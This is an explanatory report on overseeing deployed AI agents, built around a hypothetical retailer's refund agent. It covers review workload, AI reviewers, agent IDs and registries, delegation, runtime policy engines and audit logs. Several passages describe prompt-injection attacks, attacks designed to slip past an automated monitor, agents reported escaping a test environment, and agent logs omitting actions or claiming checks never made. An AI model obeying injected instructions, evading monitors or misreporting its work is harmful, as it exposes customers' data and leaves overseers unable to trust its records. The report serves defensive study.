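Suppose the retailer now runs 40 agents, each of which takes 30 consequential actions an hour, for a total of 1,200. If each review takes 30 seconds, checking every action takes ten hours of work every hour, so the retailer needs ten reviewers who never take a break. If it sends only 2% of the actions to people, they have 24 to check each hour, which takes 12 minutes, or a fifth of one reviewer's time.

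People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about 30 seconds when they had reasonably full information. Understanding a whole run takes longer. In a small study of eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that participants took an average of 90 seconds to answer one question about what an agent had done with an interface designed for the purpose, and 145 seconds with an older one. At 90 seconds each, checking every action would take 30 reviewers. The selected 2% are also likely to be the difficult cases. If each of those takes five minutes, the retailer needs two reviewers, ten times as many as at 30 seconds each.

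A more serious assumption is that the software selects the right 2% of actions for review. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 actions each hour are mistakes. If the software selects 24 actions at random, reviewers will see about one mistake every four hours, while about 50 others go through unreviewed. To include all 12 mistakes among the 24, the software has to flag every mistake and wrongly flag only 12 of the 1,188 correct actions, or about 1%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the queue will be about three times as long.

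The reviewer then has to make the right decision. Hossain and colleagues also built software to detect violations, and it found 89% of them in tests. If the retailer's software did as well, and its reviewers rejected 76% of the mistakes they saw, like the best group in the experiment, they would stop about eight of the 12 mistakes each hour. The other four would go through. This is much better than having ten bored people approve nearly everything, but the retailer would be relying mainly on its software.

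If that software had selected actions only by their amount or by the agent's confidence, it might well have missed the blender refunds. Checking each signature separately would have made it much more likely to catch them.

### Fewer approvals, planted errors and training

Asking people to review fewer actions does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of those seven. For another group, an AI reviewer allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the person. The ten included all seven that went too far, but people blocked only 54% of those seven.

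A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They received fewer prompts than the first group, but they had set most of their rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, were fairly harmless, so approving them was not always a mistake.

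With fewer approvals, nobody sees the actions the software lets through. The retailer could have people check a random sample of the unselected actions, but this would find problems slowly. If the software misses 11% of the 12 mistakes, about one in 900 of the unselected actions is wrong. A reviewer who checks 12 an hour, 40 hours a week, will find a mistake about every two weeks.

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. The retailer could occasionally insert a false claim into the approval queue, with the payment blocked, and count how often employees reject it. It would need quite a lot of false claims, because if a reviewer catches 15 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

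There is less evidence that planted errors keep people alert. One interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study recalled that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", but it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Reviewers may also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

Training can help, especially if people practise on a system's actual errors, but Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits as inconsistent. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to teach reviewers to notice their own fatigue, rotate them between jobs and keep up their skills, but did not test whether these measures work. At the retailer, approvers could spend a day a week handling claims without the agent, though this would use up some of the time the agent is supposed to save.

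They also recommend adding deliberate friction at important moments. For example, an approver might have to decide on a claim before seeing the agent's recommendation. Older studies suggest that this partly prevents people from simply following the system but makes them less willing to accept it. If the friction is too annoying, employees will probably look for a way around it.

### AI systems as reviewers

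In an experiment by Anthropic, the company's automated AI reviewer blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands and did equally well late in a session. It blocked 800 that the human testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, so adding human review would have achieved very little. In August 2026 Anthropic made the AI reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

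These were clearly dangerous commands, which are probably easier for software to recognise than subtle mistakes. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and an AI model graded the harm.

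Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in material the agent reads. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest models with the check switched on. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately tested the check with synthetic attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

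Oversight has a new weakness, because a reviewer and an agent that use the same model can make the same mistake. For example, both may overlook the signature on a delivery record. Their agreement can then be more misleading than a single answer. One developer in the Microsoft study gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they produced similar results. That confidence is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

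The retailer should therefore give its AI reviewer some independent evidence, such as the courier's record of who signed for the parcel, and preferably run it on a different model from the agent's. It also needs to test the reviewer on planted claims, just as it would test a person, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For the retailer, the equivalent might be a $5,000 refund to a business customer, which is rare enough that an employee could spend ten minutes reviewing each one.

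## Identifying and registering agents

The retailer's own reviewers know which agent they are checking, but the bank that receives a refund request may not know that an agent sent it. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar program reading the order database may not know whose it is. Both need to find out which agent it is, whom it acts for, and whom to call if it misbehaves.

### Three ways to make agents visible

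In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assess three ways to get it. An agent identifier, attached to what an agent sends out, shows the recipient that an agent is involved and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and can pause that activity. Activity logs keep a record for later investigation.

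On the weekend of the blender refunds, the bank could have used identifiers to see that one agent had requested all 300 payments. Monitoring could have paused the agent on Saturday, and an engineer could have used the logs on Monday to find the misread signatures.

The deployer is best placed to do all three because the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the deployer's systems, while a bank or airline sees only the requests it receives. Monitoring does not require storing what the agent did, just as a messaging app can delete an abusive message without keeping a copy of the chat. But the deployer has to judge each action as it happens, so monitoring works best for clear violations and obvious anomalies. Slow harms, such as a bias in hiring, may show up only in logs kept after the agent is gone.

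Some harms can be detected only by combining identification with monitoring. One agent raising a price is unremarkable, but dozens of sellers' agents raising prices in step may be colluding. A monitor can detect this only if it can tell the agents apart.

The deployer also has to choose which outputs carry an identifier, who can see it and how specific it is. For the refund agent, a payment request should probably carry an identifier for that particular agent, while a customer may need to know only that an agent handled the claim. Chan and colleagues compare these options without testing them, and call for more research into whether they are feasible.

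### What an identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides an ID into an identifier, a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are any useful facts linked to the identifier. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident records. The paper suggests that deployers start with three attributes: the system card (a document describing the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or that it created.

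Chan and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a scam. A user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent creates several others to make them, perhaps through different deployers. If the telephone company records each caller's ID, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so IDs may only save time in this case.

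The retailer needs to identify its agent at three levels. The model is a specific version of a language model that thousands of other companies may also use. The product is the refund agent itself, with its harness, instructions and tools. An instance is a single run, such as the one that handled the cracked kettle. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier with one part for the system and another for the instance, so the kettle run might have the identifier "refund-agent-7:48213". The first part should change whenever the underlying model does.

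The right level depends on what has gone wrong. If a customer hijacks run 48213 by hiding instructions in an email, the retailer should stop that run, but the others may be fine. If version 7 contains an outdated returns policy, every run of version 7 is suspect. If the model is bad at reading signatures, other companies that use it would want to know. A bank that could identify only the model would have to block all of those companies to stop one bad refund agent.

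The deployer is the natural issuer of an instance's ID because it starts the run, but others may have to vouch for some of the information attached to it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an ID from two things it can carry, identity binding and certification. Identity binding ties the agent to a person or company, much as a licence plate ties a car to its keeper. Certification is a claim about the agent made by its user, its deployer or an outside auditor, for example that it can use only certain tools. Binding need not make anyone's name public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a criminal investigation.

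According to *IDs for AI Systems*, the bank then has to check that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. An encrypted connection protects against alteration, and a digital signature confirms the issuer. Proving that the ID belongs to the agent is harder because a thief can copy a genuine ID, so the issuer also has to bind the ID cryptographically to what the agent sends. Even then, the bank has to trust the issuer, who may have made a mistake.

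Companies already give software API keys, which work much like passwords. But a key usually identifies an account to one service and cannot link an agent's activity across several. If the bank cancels the refund agent's key, the email provider will not know that anything is wrong.

### Delegating authority step by step

An identifier shows which agent is requesting a payment, but not whether anyone authorized the request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way for a service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used protocols for logging in to websites and giving one application access to another.

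Their design uses three digital tokens, one for the person, one for the agent and one for the authority passed between them. At the retailer, it could work like this:

1. The head of customer service logs in to the system that already handles staff accounts. It issues a token that confirms who they are.
2. They register the refund agent with the same system. The agent gets its own token, containing its identifier and perhaps a description of what it can and cannot do.
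3. They sign a delegation token that refers to the other two. It allows refunds of up to $100 per order, to the original payment method, for the next three months.
4. When the kettle claim arrives, the agent sends the payment system a request for $45 along with its credentials.
5. The payment system checks the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together and that the grant is still valid, and compares the request with the limits. Then it pays.
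6. The grant expires after three months, or earlier if the head of customer service revokes it. From then on the payment system rejects the agent's requests, even if the agent is still running.

Revoking an agent's authority takes effect only when the system relying on it next checks for revocations. If a payment system checks once an hour, an agent could keep making payments for up to an hour after someone has withdrawn its authority.

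Without such a scheme, the agent might use the customer-service department's shared login, and its refunds would look like any employee's. Under the scheme, the payment record shows which agent acted and who authorised it. This would not establish who was at fault for a bad refund, but the retailer would know whom to ask first.

South and colleagues want ordinary software to enforce the limits on an agent, especially on which data and tools it can use. A phrase like "sensitive data" is too vague for software to enforce. They suggest that a person describe the limits in plain language, have a language model turn them into precise rules, and then check the result. For example, "it can look up orders but not change them" would become read-only access to the order database. They acknowledge that people may miss errors in the translation, and leave its reliability to future work.

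The delegation token in this example would not have prevented the blender refunds, because each refund was within the token's limits. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) also checks a running total. Before a payment, it reserves the amount against both the per-transaction and overall limits, then issues a single-use credential. If $60 of the refund agent's daily allowance is left and two runs each request $45 at the same moment, only one gets the credential.

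Delegation is also useful between strangers. Suppose a customer's personal agent emails the retailer to request a refund to a new bank account. The retailer could ask for proof that the customer authorised it. Companies have begun to build such checks for shopping. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for instance, a user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of a particular transaction, according to *Provable Authority*.

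South and colleagues note two drawbacks of their design. Users may have to sign in separately to authorise an agent at each service, and the company that runs the login system can track which services each agent uses. They discuss an alternative called verifiable credentials, which are signed documents that an agent can show directly to a service, revealing only the facts that service needs. These protect privacy better, but the tools for renewing and revoking them are less mature. The paper supports its design with worked examples, not a trial in a working organisation.

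### A registry entry for the refund agent

Tokens deal with one request at a time. If a supplier announces that it is withdrawing a model, the retailer needs to know which of its 40 agents use it, and for that it needs a registry. An entry for the refund agent, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | refund-agent-7 |
| Owner | Head of customer service (deputy: support manager) |
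| Purpose | Settle refund claims from customers who bought goods online |
| Model version | Supplier's general-purpose model, version 4.2, unchanged since approval |
| Tools | Search orders, draft replies, request a fraud rating, issue refunds |
| Data access | Support inbox and orders, read-only. No access to full card numbers |
| Limits | $100 per order and $2,000 a day without approval, to the original payment method only |
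| Risk class | Medium: it pays out money and reads personal data, but its refunds are capped |
| Approved | October 5, 2026, by the finance director |
| Next review | April 5, 2027, or before any change of model, tools or limits |
| Status | Active |

An entry for version 7 covers all of its runs. The agent may start hundreds of runs a day, so their individual identifiers belong in the activity log. The retailer should fill in the agent's tools and data access automatically from its actual permissions, because a description typed by hand may be wrong within a couple of months.

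The registry is much more useful if other systems depend on it. If the payment system accepts requests only from agents whose status is "active", a department must register an agent before that agent can issue refunds. The retailer can also compare the registry with its list of valid credentials. Any credential missing from the registry probably belongs to an unapproved agent.

### Private, shared and public registries

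A registry inside one company is the easiest to build. The retailer controls all of its own agents, so it can require complete entries and switch off any agent missing from the registry. The retailer also benefits immediately, whereas the IDs in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* are useful only if other parties recognise them. But the bank cannot see the retailer's registry and has no particular reason to trust it.

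Companies that deal with each other regularly could share a registry of their agents. A bank could then look up a retailer's refund agent and see that the retailer takes responsibility for it, without learning the agent's instructions or which databases it reads. The members would have to agree on what an entry must contain and who may expel a company whose agents misbehave. They might also be reluctant to reveal to competitors how many agents they run and what for.

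*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a shared system that has run since March 2026. Kroehl works for MolTrust, the company behind it. One sample authorisation lets a shopping agent spend up to 250,000 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) per transaction, at no more than 20 requests an hour, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. The authorisation expires after three months, and the issuer can revoke it sooner. Anyone can check a signed credential independently, but one organisation runs the registry. If a request breaks the rules, the system issues a signed refusal, and the company relying on the system decides whether to act on that refusal. The live system shows that such a registry can operate, but not how much fraud it prevents.

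A public register would let anyone look up an agent, including a customer with a complaint or a journalist counting the agents a government department uses. It would also let attackers find the agents that can move money, so a public entry should probably contain less than a private one. For the refund agent, it might be enough to publish the retailer's name, the agent's purpose, its status and a contact address, and to leave out the $100 limit, which would mainly help fraudsters.

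### The ETHOS proposal

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a global registry called ETHOS that no single government or company would control. It would run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and that is very hard to alter. Every agent would have a global ID linked to its risk class, performance record and audit results.

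Much of the enforcement would be automatic. Data feeds called oracles would supply reports on an agent's performance, and independent validators would check them. The validators would put down a deposit and lose some of it if they approved false data. Programs on the blockchain would then compare the agent's record with the rules, and could raise its risk class or revoke its certificates. Developers, regulators, auditors, users and others would vote on the rules.

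ETHOS has four risk classes:

| Risk class | Examples | Controls | Liability and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Mass surveillance, manipulative systems | Ban, with severe penalties | None, since such agents would be illegal |
| High | Medical diagnosis, judicial decisions, financial management | Strict oversight, continuous monitoring, frequent audits | Registration as a legal entity and compulsory insurance |
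| Moderate | Customer service, workplace tools, education | Disclosure to users, privacy and bias checks, periodic audits | Operator accountable, with compulsory insurance |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, recreational AI | Self-certification and basic compliance | Operator generally liable, with optional insurance |

The refund agent does customer service, which is moderate risk, but it also pays out money, which might make it high risk. Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that many agents have mixed risks like this. They also put personal assistants in the lowest class, where insurance is optional, even though one of their own examples is a personal assistant that makes an expensive transaction its user never allowed. Classifying agents by what they can do, such as how much money they can move, would probably work better than classifying them by type of product.

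The legal entities are the most controversial part because they would let a highly autonomous agent itself be held liable for damage. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as an extension of the "electronic personhood" once debated in the European Parliament, and says that legal scholars still contest it. Chaffer and colleagues present it as an idea to explore and keep developers and operators primarily responsible.

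A blockchain also seems unlikely to solve the main problems. It can show that nobody has changed an entry, but it also preserves any false entry that the validators accept. Chaffer and colleagues want to record agents' inputs permanently, including medical records in one example, and protect them with encryption and restricted access, but patients could not then have their records deleted. Voting may not spread power widely either, since studies that Kroehl cites found that a few participants often dominate organisations governed by such votes.

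Chaffer and colleagues describe ETHOS as conceptual and say that it lacks empirical validation. They suggest piloting it in a single industry, such as finance. Finance seems a sensible place to start because banks already verify their customers' identities and could lose money if an agent is not what it appears to be.

### Bills in the US Congress

As of April 2026, the United States had no federal law on AI identity, according to *AI Identity* (2026). The closest thing to a registration law is a bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner released as a draft in June 2026 and introduced on July 21. It would create a registry of trusted AI agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and have NIST write technical standards, according to Warner's office (2026).

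The stated purpose of the *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a draft bill published by Senator Mark Warner's office, is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* explains that platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users would have to let people use outside agents to manage their accounts and transactions. Those agents would have to act in their users' interests.

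According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, the draft's registry would list companies that sell agent software, so it would not list every running agent. Independent bodies could certify providers. Biometric Update reports that a certified provider would be presumed to follow the core rules, though others could challenge that presumption with evidence. A provider could lose its registration for breaking the rules. Platforms could refuse access to unregistered providers and to those whose agents kept acting after a user had withdrawn consent.

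Only registered agents would therefore be guaranteed access to large platforms. A company selling personal shopping agents would have a strong reason to register them, but the scheme would probably not cover the retailer's refund agent because it acts for the retailer, not a consumer.

Warner cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face when introducing the bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, OpenAI reported that its own agents had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment, and a follow-up investigation found that about 700 agents were involved. The incident is a good argument for identifying agents quickly, but a weaker one for this registry, because OpenAI was still testing the models and a list of companies that sell consumer agents would not have shown that these agents had escaped.

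A second bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, addresses that problem more directly. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in September 2026 to create national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down potentially dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). A company could hardly identify and monitor such agents without some kind of internal inventory, whether or not it had to publish one.

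### Privacy and concentration of power

If people use agents for shopping, banking and correspondence, a record of what an agent does also reveals much about its user's life. *IDs for AI Systems* compares agent IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. It also warns that if IDs carry extra information about users, services could use it to rank people and unfairly deny some of them access.

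A service can check what it needs to without learning everything about who is behind an agent. A bank, for example, has to know that a retailer stands behind a refund, but not which employee was on duty. South and colleagues mention giving an agent a different pseudonym at each service, so that services cannot combine their records. But this makes it harder to trace a malfunctioning agent from one service to the next, which is one of the main reasons to have IDs. An intermediary that can link the pseudonyms after an incident is a reasonable compromise if people trust it, though its records would be an obvious target for hackers and governments.

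Identification can also concentrate power. If banks and shops accept only agents from a few approved deployers, people will have to use those deployers even if they log far too much or work badly in the user's language. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for risky services. To help people who run their own agents, they suggest following the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates. A similar service for agents would keep the cost of an ID low, but it would not stop a large platform from rejecting agents that compete with its own. The AI AGENT Act addresses that problem more directly by giving registered providers a right of access.

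### Agents that never register

A fraudster who runs an agent on their own computer has no reason to register it. They could also steal or borrow an ID. A registry therefore cannot list every dangerous agent, and the most dangerous ones are probably the least likely to appear in it.

Services can still treat unidentified agents more cautiously. A bank might let them check a balance but require an ID for a large transfer. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that agents without IDs keep some access, perhaps at a slower rate. Cloud companies could also ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to show that they use identifiers or monitoring, although this would give the companies more reason to watch what their customers do.

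Identifying agents is easier when they connect through an interface built for software, such as an API. But an agent can instead use the ordinary website as a person would, and tests designed to tell people from machines have become unreliable. A bank, for example, may then have to demand proof that a human is making a transfer, which inconveniences everyone and creates privacy problems.

Even honest companies' entries go out of date. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card. An outdated entry can be worse than none, because the bank may rely on a safety test of a model that the agent no longer uses. Regular audits help, and so does requiring somebody to renew each entry before it expires.

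### A known agent can still be unsafe

The refund agent could have passed every identity check on the weekend of the blender refunds, because it was the right agent, worked for the retailer and stayed within its limit on each order. *AI Identity* explains that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do, partly because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Anyone with a copy of a model can also run many instances of it at once, so one instance's good record is weak evidence of how another will behave with different instructions.

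Certificates are supposed to fill this gap, but they depend on somebody checking what they certify. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without examining them. One study found that the certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

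It therefore makes sense to certify only what someone can verify, such as which tools an agent can use or how much it can spend. A certificate that the refund agent cannot pay more than $2,000 a day without approval would be useful to the bank. But a certificate that the agent is "safe" would be useful only if the bank knew who had tested the agent, on what kinds of claims, and how often it had paid the wrong people.

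## Enforcing rules and keeping records while an agent runs

A certificate that the refund agent cannot pay more than $2,000 a day without approval is reliable only if software enforces the limit. Runtime enforcement means checking an agent's actions against rules while it runs and blocking those that break them. The simplest kind is a list of permissions, which might let the refund agent look up orders but not edit them. Such lists prevent a lot of harm, but they apply to each action separately.

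Suppose the retailer lets the agent send routine replies by itself. A fraudster sends the support inbox an email containing hidden instructions to look up another customer's record and send it to an outside address. The agent has permission to read customer records, which it needs to settle claims, and to email outside addresses, so that it can reply to customers. Both actions pass the permission check, and the fraudster gets the customer's home address and order history.

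### Policies that depend on earlier steps

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes judging each action in light of what the agent has already done. It defines a policy as a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent and whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its owner and purpose. P_i is the path so far, which lists the type, input and output of each completed step. The proposed next action, s*, has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is information shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the action would break policy j.

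Access control is a special case that does not depend on the path. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's allowed list and 1 if it isn't, so the email to the fraudster gets a 0 whatever the agent has just read.

One of the paper's example policies grades data by sensitivity. When an agent tries to send something outside the organisation, the policy scores the attempt by dividing the highest sensitivity the agent has accessed so far by the top of the scale. Suppose the retailer's scale goes up to 5, with ordinary incoming emails and product descriptions at 1 and customer records at 4. In the fraud case, P_i contains two steps (reading the email and looking up the record) and s* is an email to an outside address, so the policy returns 4/5 = 0.8. If the agent had looked up a product description instead of the customer record, the same email would score 0.2.

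A policy engine, which is software outside the agent, calculates every policy's score before the action runs and combines them:

v_i = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…(1 − π_n)

If a second policy, which discourages very long runs, returns 0.1, the combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82. The retailer might allow actions that score below 0.3, block those above 0.95, and have an employee decide the rest. At 0.82, this action would go to an employee, who would see the unfamiliar address and hopefully refuse.

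When a company has many policies, the formula can turn low individual scores into a high combined one. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so the engine would pause an action that scored low on every policy. The formula also needs the scores to be real probabilities, and there is not yet enough data on actual violations to calibrate them. The paper describes an engine from Kyvvu, where two of its three authors work, that treats the scores only as a measure of severity. These problems may not matter much in practice because, according to the paper, most policies will probably be yes-or-no rules, such as "no payment without an earlier fraud check".

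A bigger problem for the retailer is that an honest reply to a customer about their own order also scores 0.8. Unless the rule distinguishes that customer's address from everyone else's, employees will have to approve nearly every email.

### Testing rules on recorded attacks

Such rules can also flag harmless work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked five general rules against recordings from AgentDojo, a public test of how agents cope with prompt injection. Each rule required approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting data or paying money. On runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

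The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action. A narrower rule flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms from 11 of 25 harmless banking runs to six, but the share of attacks detected fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

But attackers can sometimes write part of that history. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker, the rule missed 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and the rule detected as many attacks as before. No agent ran during these tests, so the results don't show how an agent would behave after being blocked.

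A similar rule would let the refund agent send a customer's data only to the address on that customer's account. The policy engine should get the address from the customer database, never from the incoming email.

### AgentBound

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a framework that checks each action an agent takes against three sets of rules. The delegation defines what the agent may do. The constitution, which the agent's owner signs, defines when the agent should use that permission, including which actions need a person's approval. The site action contract, which comes from the system that will carry out the action, describes the action's effects, such as whether it can be undone.

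Each check returns permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. *xChk* (2026), a proposal for verifying identities, writes this order as Deny < Review < Permit. If the checks attach conditions, all of them apply. For example, if the delegation permits a $45 refund but the constitution requires review because an employee has left a note on the order, the result is review. The refund can go ahead once an employee approves it.

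Approval cannot override a denial, so if the retailer's delegation denies refunds above $100, no employee can approve a $300 refund through the agent. The delegation should instead allow the largest refund the agent may ever issue, and a rule in the constitution should send every refund above $100 to a person for approval.

AgentBound produces a receipt for every decision. It contains the action, the delegation's identifier, the versions of the constitution and the contract, each verdict, the final outcome and the signatures. In one example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its receipt lists delegation d-118 and version 3 of the constitution. The delegation's verdict is "permit", the constitution's is "review", and the final outcome is "review", which requires human approval. The agent signs first, and the AgentBound service then signs the whole receipt, including the agent's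 signature, so later changes are detectable.

An outside auditor can replay the decision:

1. Check both signatures.
2. Retrieve the exact versions of the rules that the receipt refers to.
3. Run the recorded action through those rules again.
4. Compare the new verdict with the one on the receipt.

A mismatch on replay would suggest that the service had not followed its own rules. An action can still be wrong when the replay matches. The 300 blender refunds would all match, because each was below the limit and the agent had reported the parcel as missing.

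If the refund agent works through a backlog every night, no employee is there to renew its authority, and the rules may have changed since the previous night. AgentBound gives a long-running agent like this a standing delegation, which specifies its maximum powers, schedule and expiry date. At the start of each night's work, the service uses the delegation to create a short-lived credential tied to the latest constitution. The delegation cannot authorise a refund directly. If the head of customer service tightens the rules on Tuesday afternoon, the new rules apply that night. If the head revokes the delegation, the agent gets no new credential, although one already in use may keep working until it expires.

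Kaul and colleagues, two of whom work at eBay, designed their own test, AgentBound-Bench, but report no results from it. The test would compare AgentBound's verdicts with predefined correct answers and count how many violations get through. A high score would show that the software applies its rules correctly, but a company could still have written bad rules. AgentBound also depends on every action passing through it and on nobody having stolen its signing keys.

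### What an activity log has to contain

A receipt explains why the software allowed an action. To work out what happened, an investigator also needs to know what the agent had read and what the action did. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* wants each record to show who acted, under what authority, on what, under which policy and with what outcome. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields, including the source of the information and the state of the system before and after each action. For the cracked kettle, a record with invented details might look like this:

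| What to record | Entry for the kettle refund | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and run | refund-agent-7:48213 | Harness |
| Versions | Model 4.2, instructions 12, refund tool 3 | Harness |
| What the agent had read | The customer's email and the result of the order search | Harness |
| Action and exact details | Refund $45 for one kettle to the original card | Policy engine |
| Authority and rules | Delegation d-204, policy version 9, verdict "permit" | Policy engine |
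| Approval | None required | Approval service |
| Outcome | Payment accepted at 14:02, with a reference number | Payment system |
| Change | Total refunded on this order rose from $0 to $45 | Order database |

The last column matters because a company may want to use the log as proof. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation under an employee's name, but the separate server that issues approvals had none for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the firm's policy. On another occasion, the mail system recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's own log listed three.

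One such exception disproves the firm's claim. Zhao argues that to support the claim, the firm needs evidence that rules out unrecorded emails, such as a record from a mail system that neither the agent nor the team running it can change. The retailer's payment system could provide similar evidence for refunds.

### Records that go missing

Companies often protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But a hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own harness. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

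A crash can also delete the newest entries, leaving a shorter chain that still looks valid. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a policy engine that saves each decision before returning it, and returns an error if it cannot save. Shaw made 155,946 requests over 70 runs while deliberately causing crashes, network failures and full disks, and found no missing record for any decision the engine had returned. In a comparison setup, the database confirmed records before writing them to disk. Over five runs with crashes, it lost the records of seven decisions that the requesting software had already received, and every chain still passed its checks.

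Even a complete log of decisions can show permission for an action that never ran, because the permission may arrive too late. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the requesting software's two-second deadline. To know whether an action ran, the retailer needs the payment system's confirmation as well as the policy engine's "permit".

### Agent Behavior Mining

Reading logs one at a time is slow, and patterns across hundreds of runs are easy to miss. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) adapts process mining, which uses a business process's records to reconstruct how it actually runs. The method converts an agent's prompts, model calls, tool calls and handovers into a standard format that existing process-mining software can read.

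They tried this with a simulated coffee shop run by four agents that took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled complaints. Eighteen practitioners, including consultants, software architects and a security expert, used the agents for an hour and produced 371 logged cases. Some of the failures were deliberate.

The resulting charts showed, for example, that the order agent sometimes skipped the step that calculates the total. For similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time in 13 cases but not in the other four. Neither problem would be obvious from the finished orders. The model calls cost $9.82 in total, or less than three cents per case.

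In a survey afterwards, 83% of the 18 practitioners reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency, and 72% found the information helpful or very helpful. The most popular feature, which 78% chose as valuable, was the comparison of different routes through the same task. Vu and colleagues did not test whether the charts helped anyone make better decisions or prevent errors, and the cases did not come from a working business. All of the authors work at SAP, which sells process-mining software.

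For the retailer, the method might be most useful after an update. If 2% of refunds skipped the fraud check last month and 15% do this month, somebody should find out why before looking at individual claims.

### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence

One software architect in the study asked for a generated paragraph explaining why each result had appeared. This would be convenient, but a model's account of its reasons is weaker evidence than a record of its actions. The payment system creates a record when it processes a payment, whereas a model's explanation can omit what influenced the action or describe a check that never took place. The refund agent could write "I have checked the delivery record" without opening it, and the list of tool calls would show whether it had.

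Some models also produce no written reasoning, and others produce it only with certain settings. Vu and colleagues point out that an analyst may then see that an agent departed from the expected process, but not why.

Reasoning is still worth keeping when it is available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including plans the agent rejected. If the reasoning behind the blender refunds kept mentioning a missing signature, an engineer would know where to look first, but would then have to check the reasoning against the courier's record.

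### The Replit database deletion

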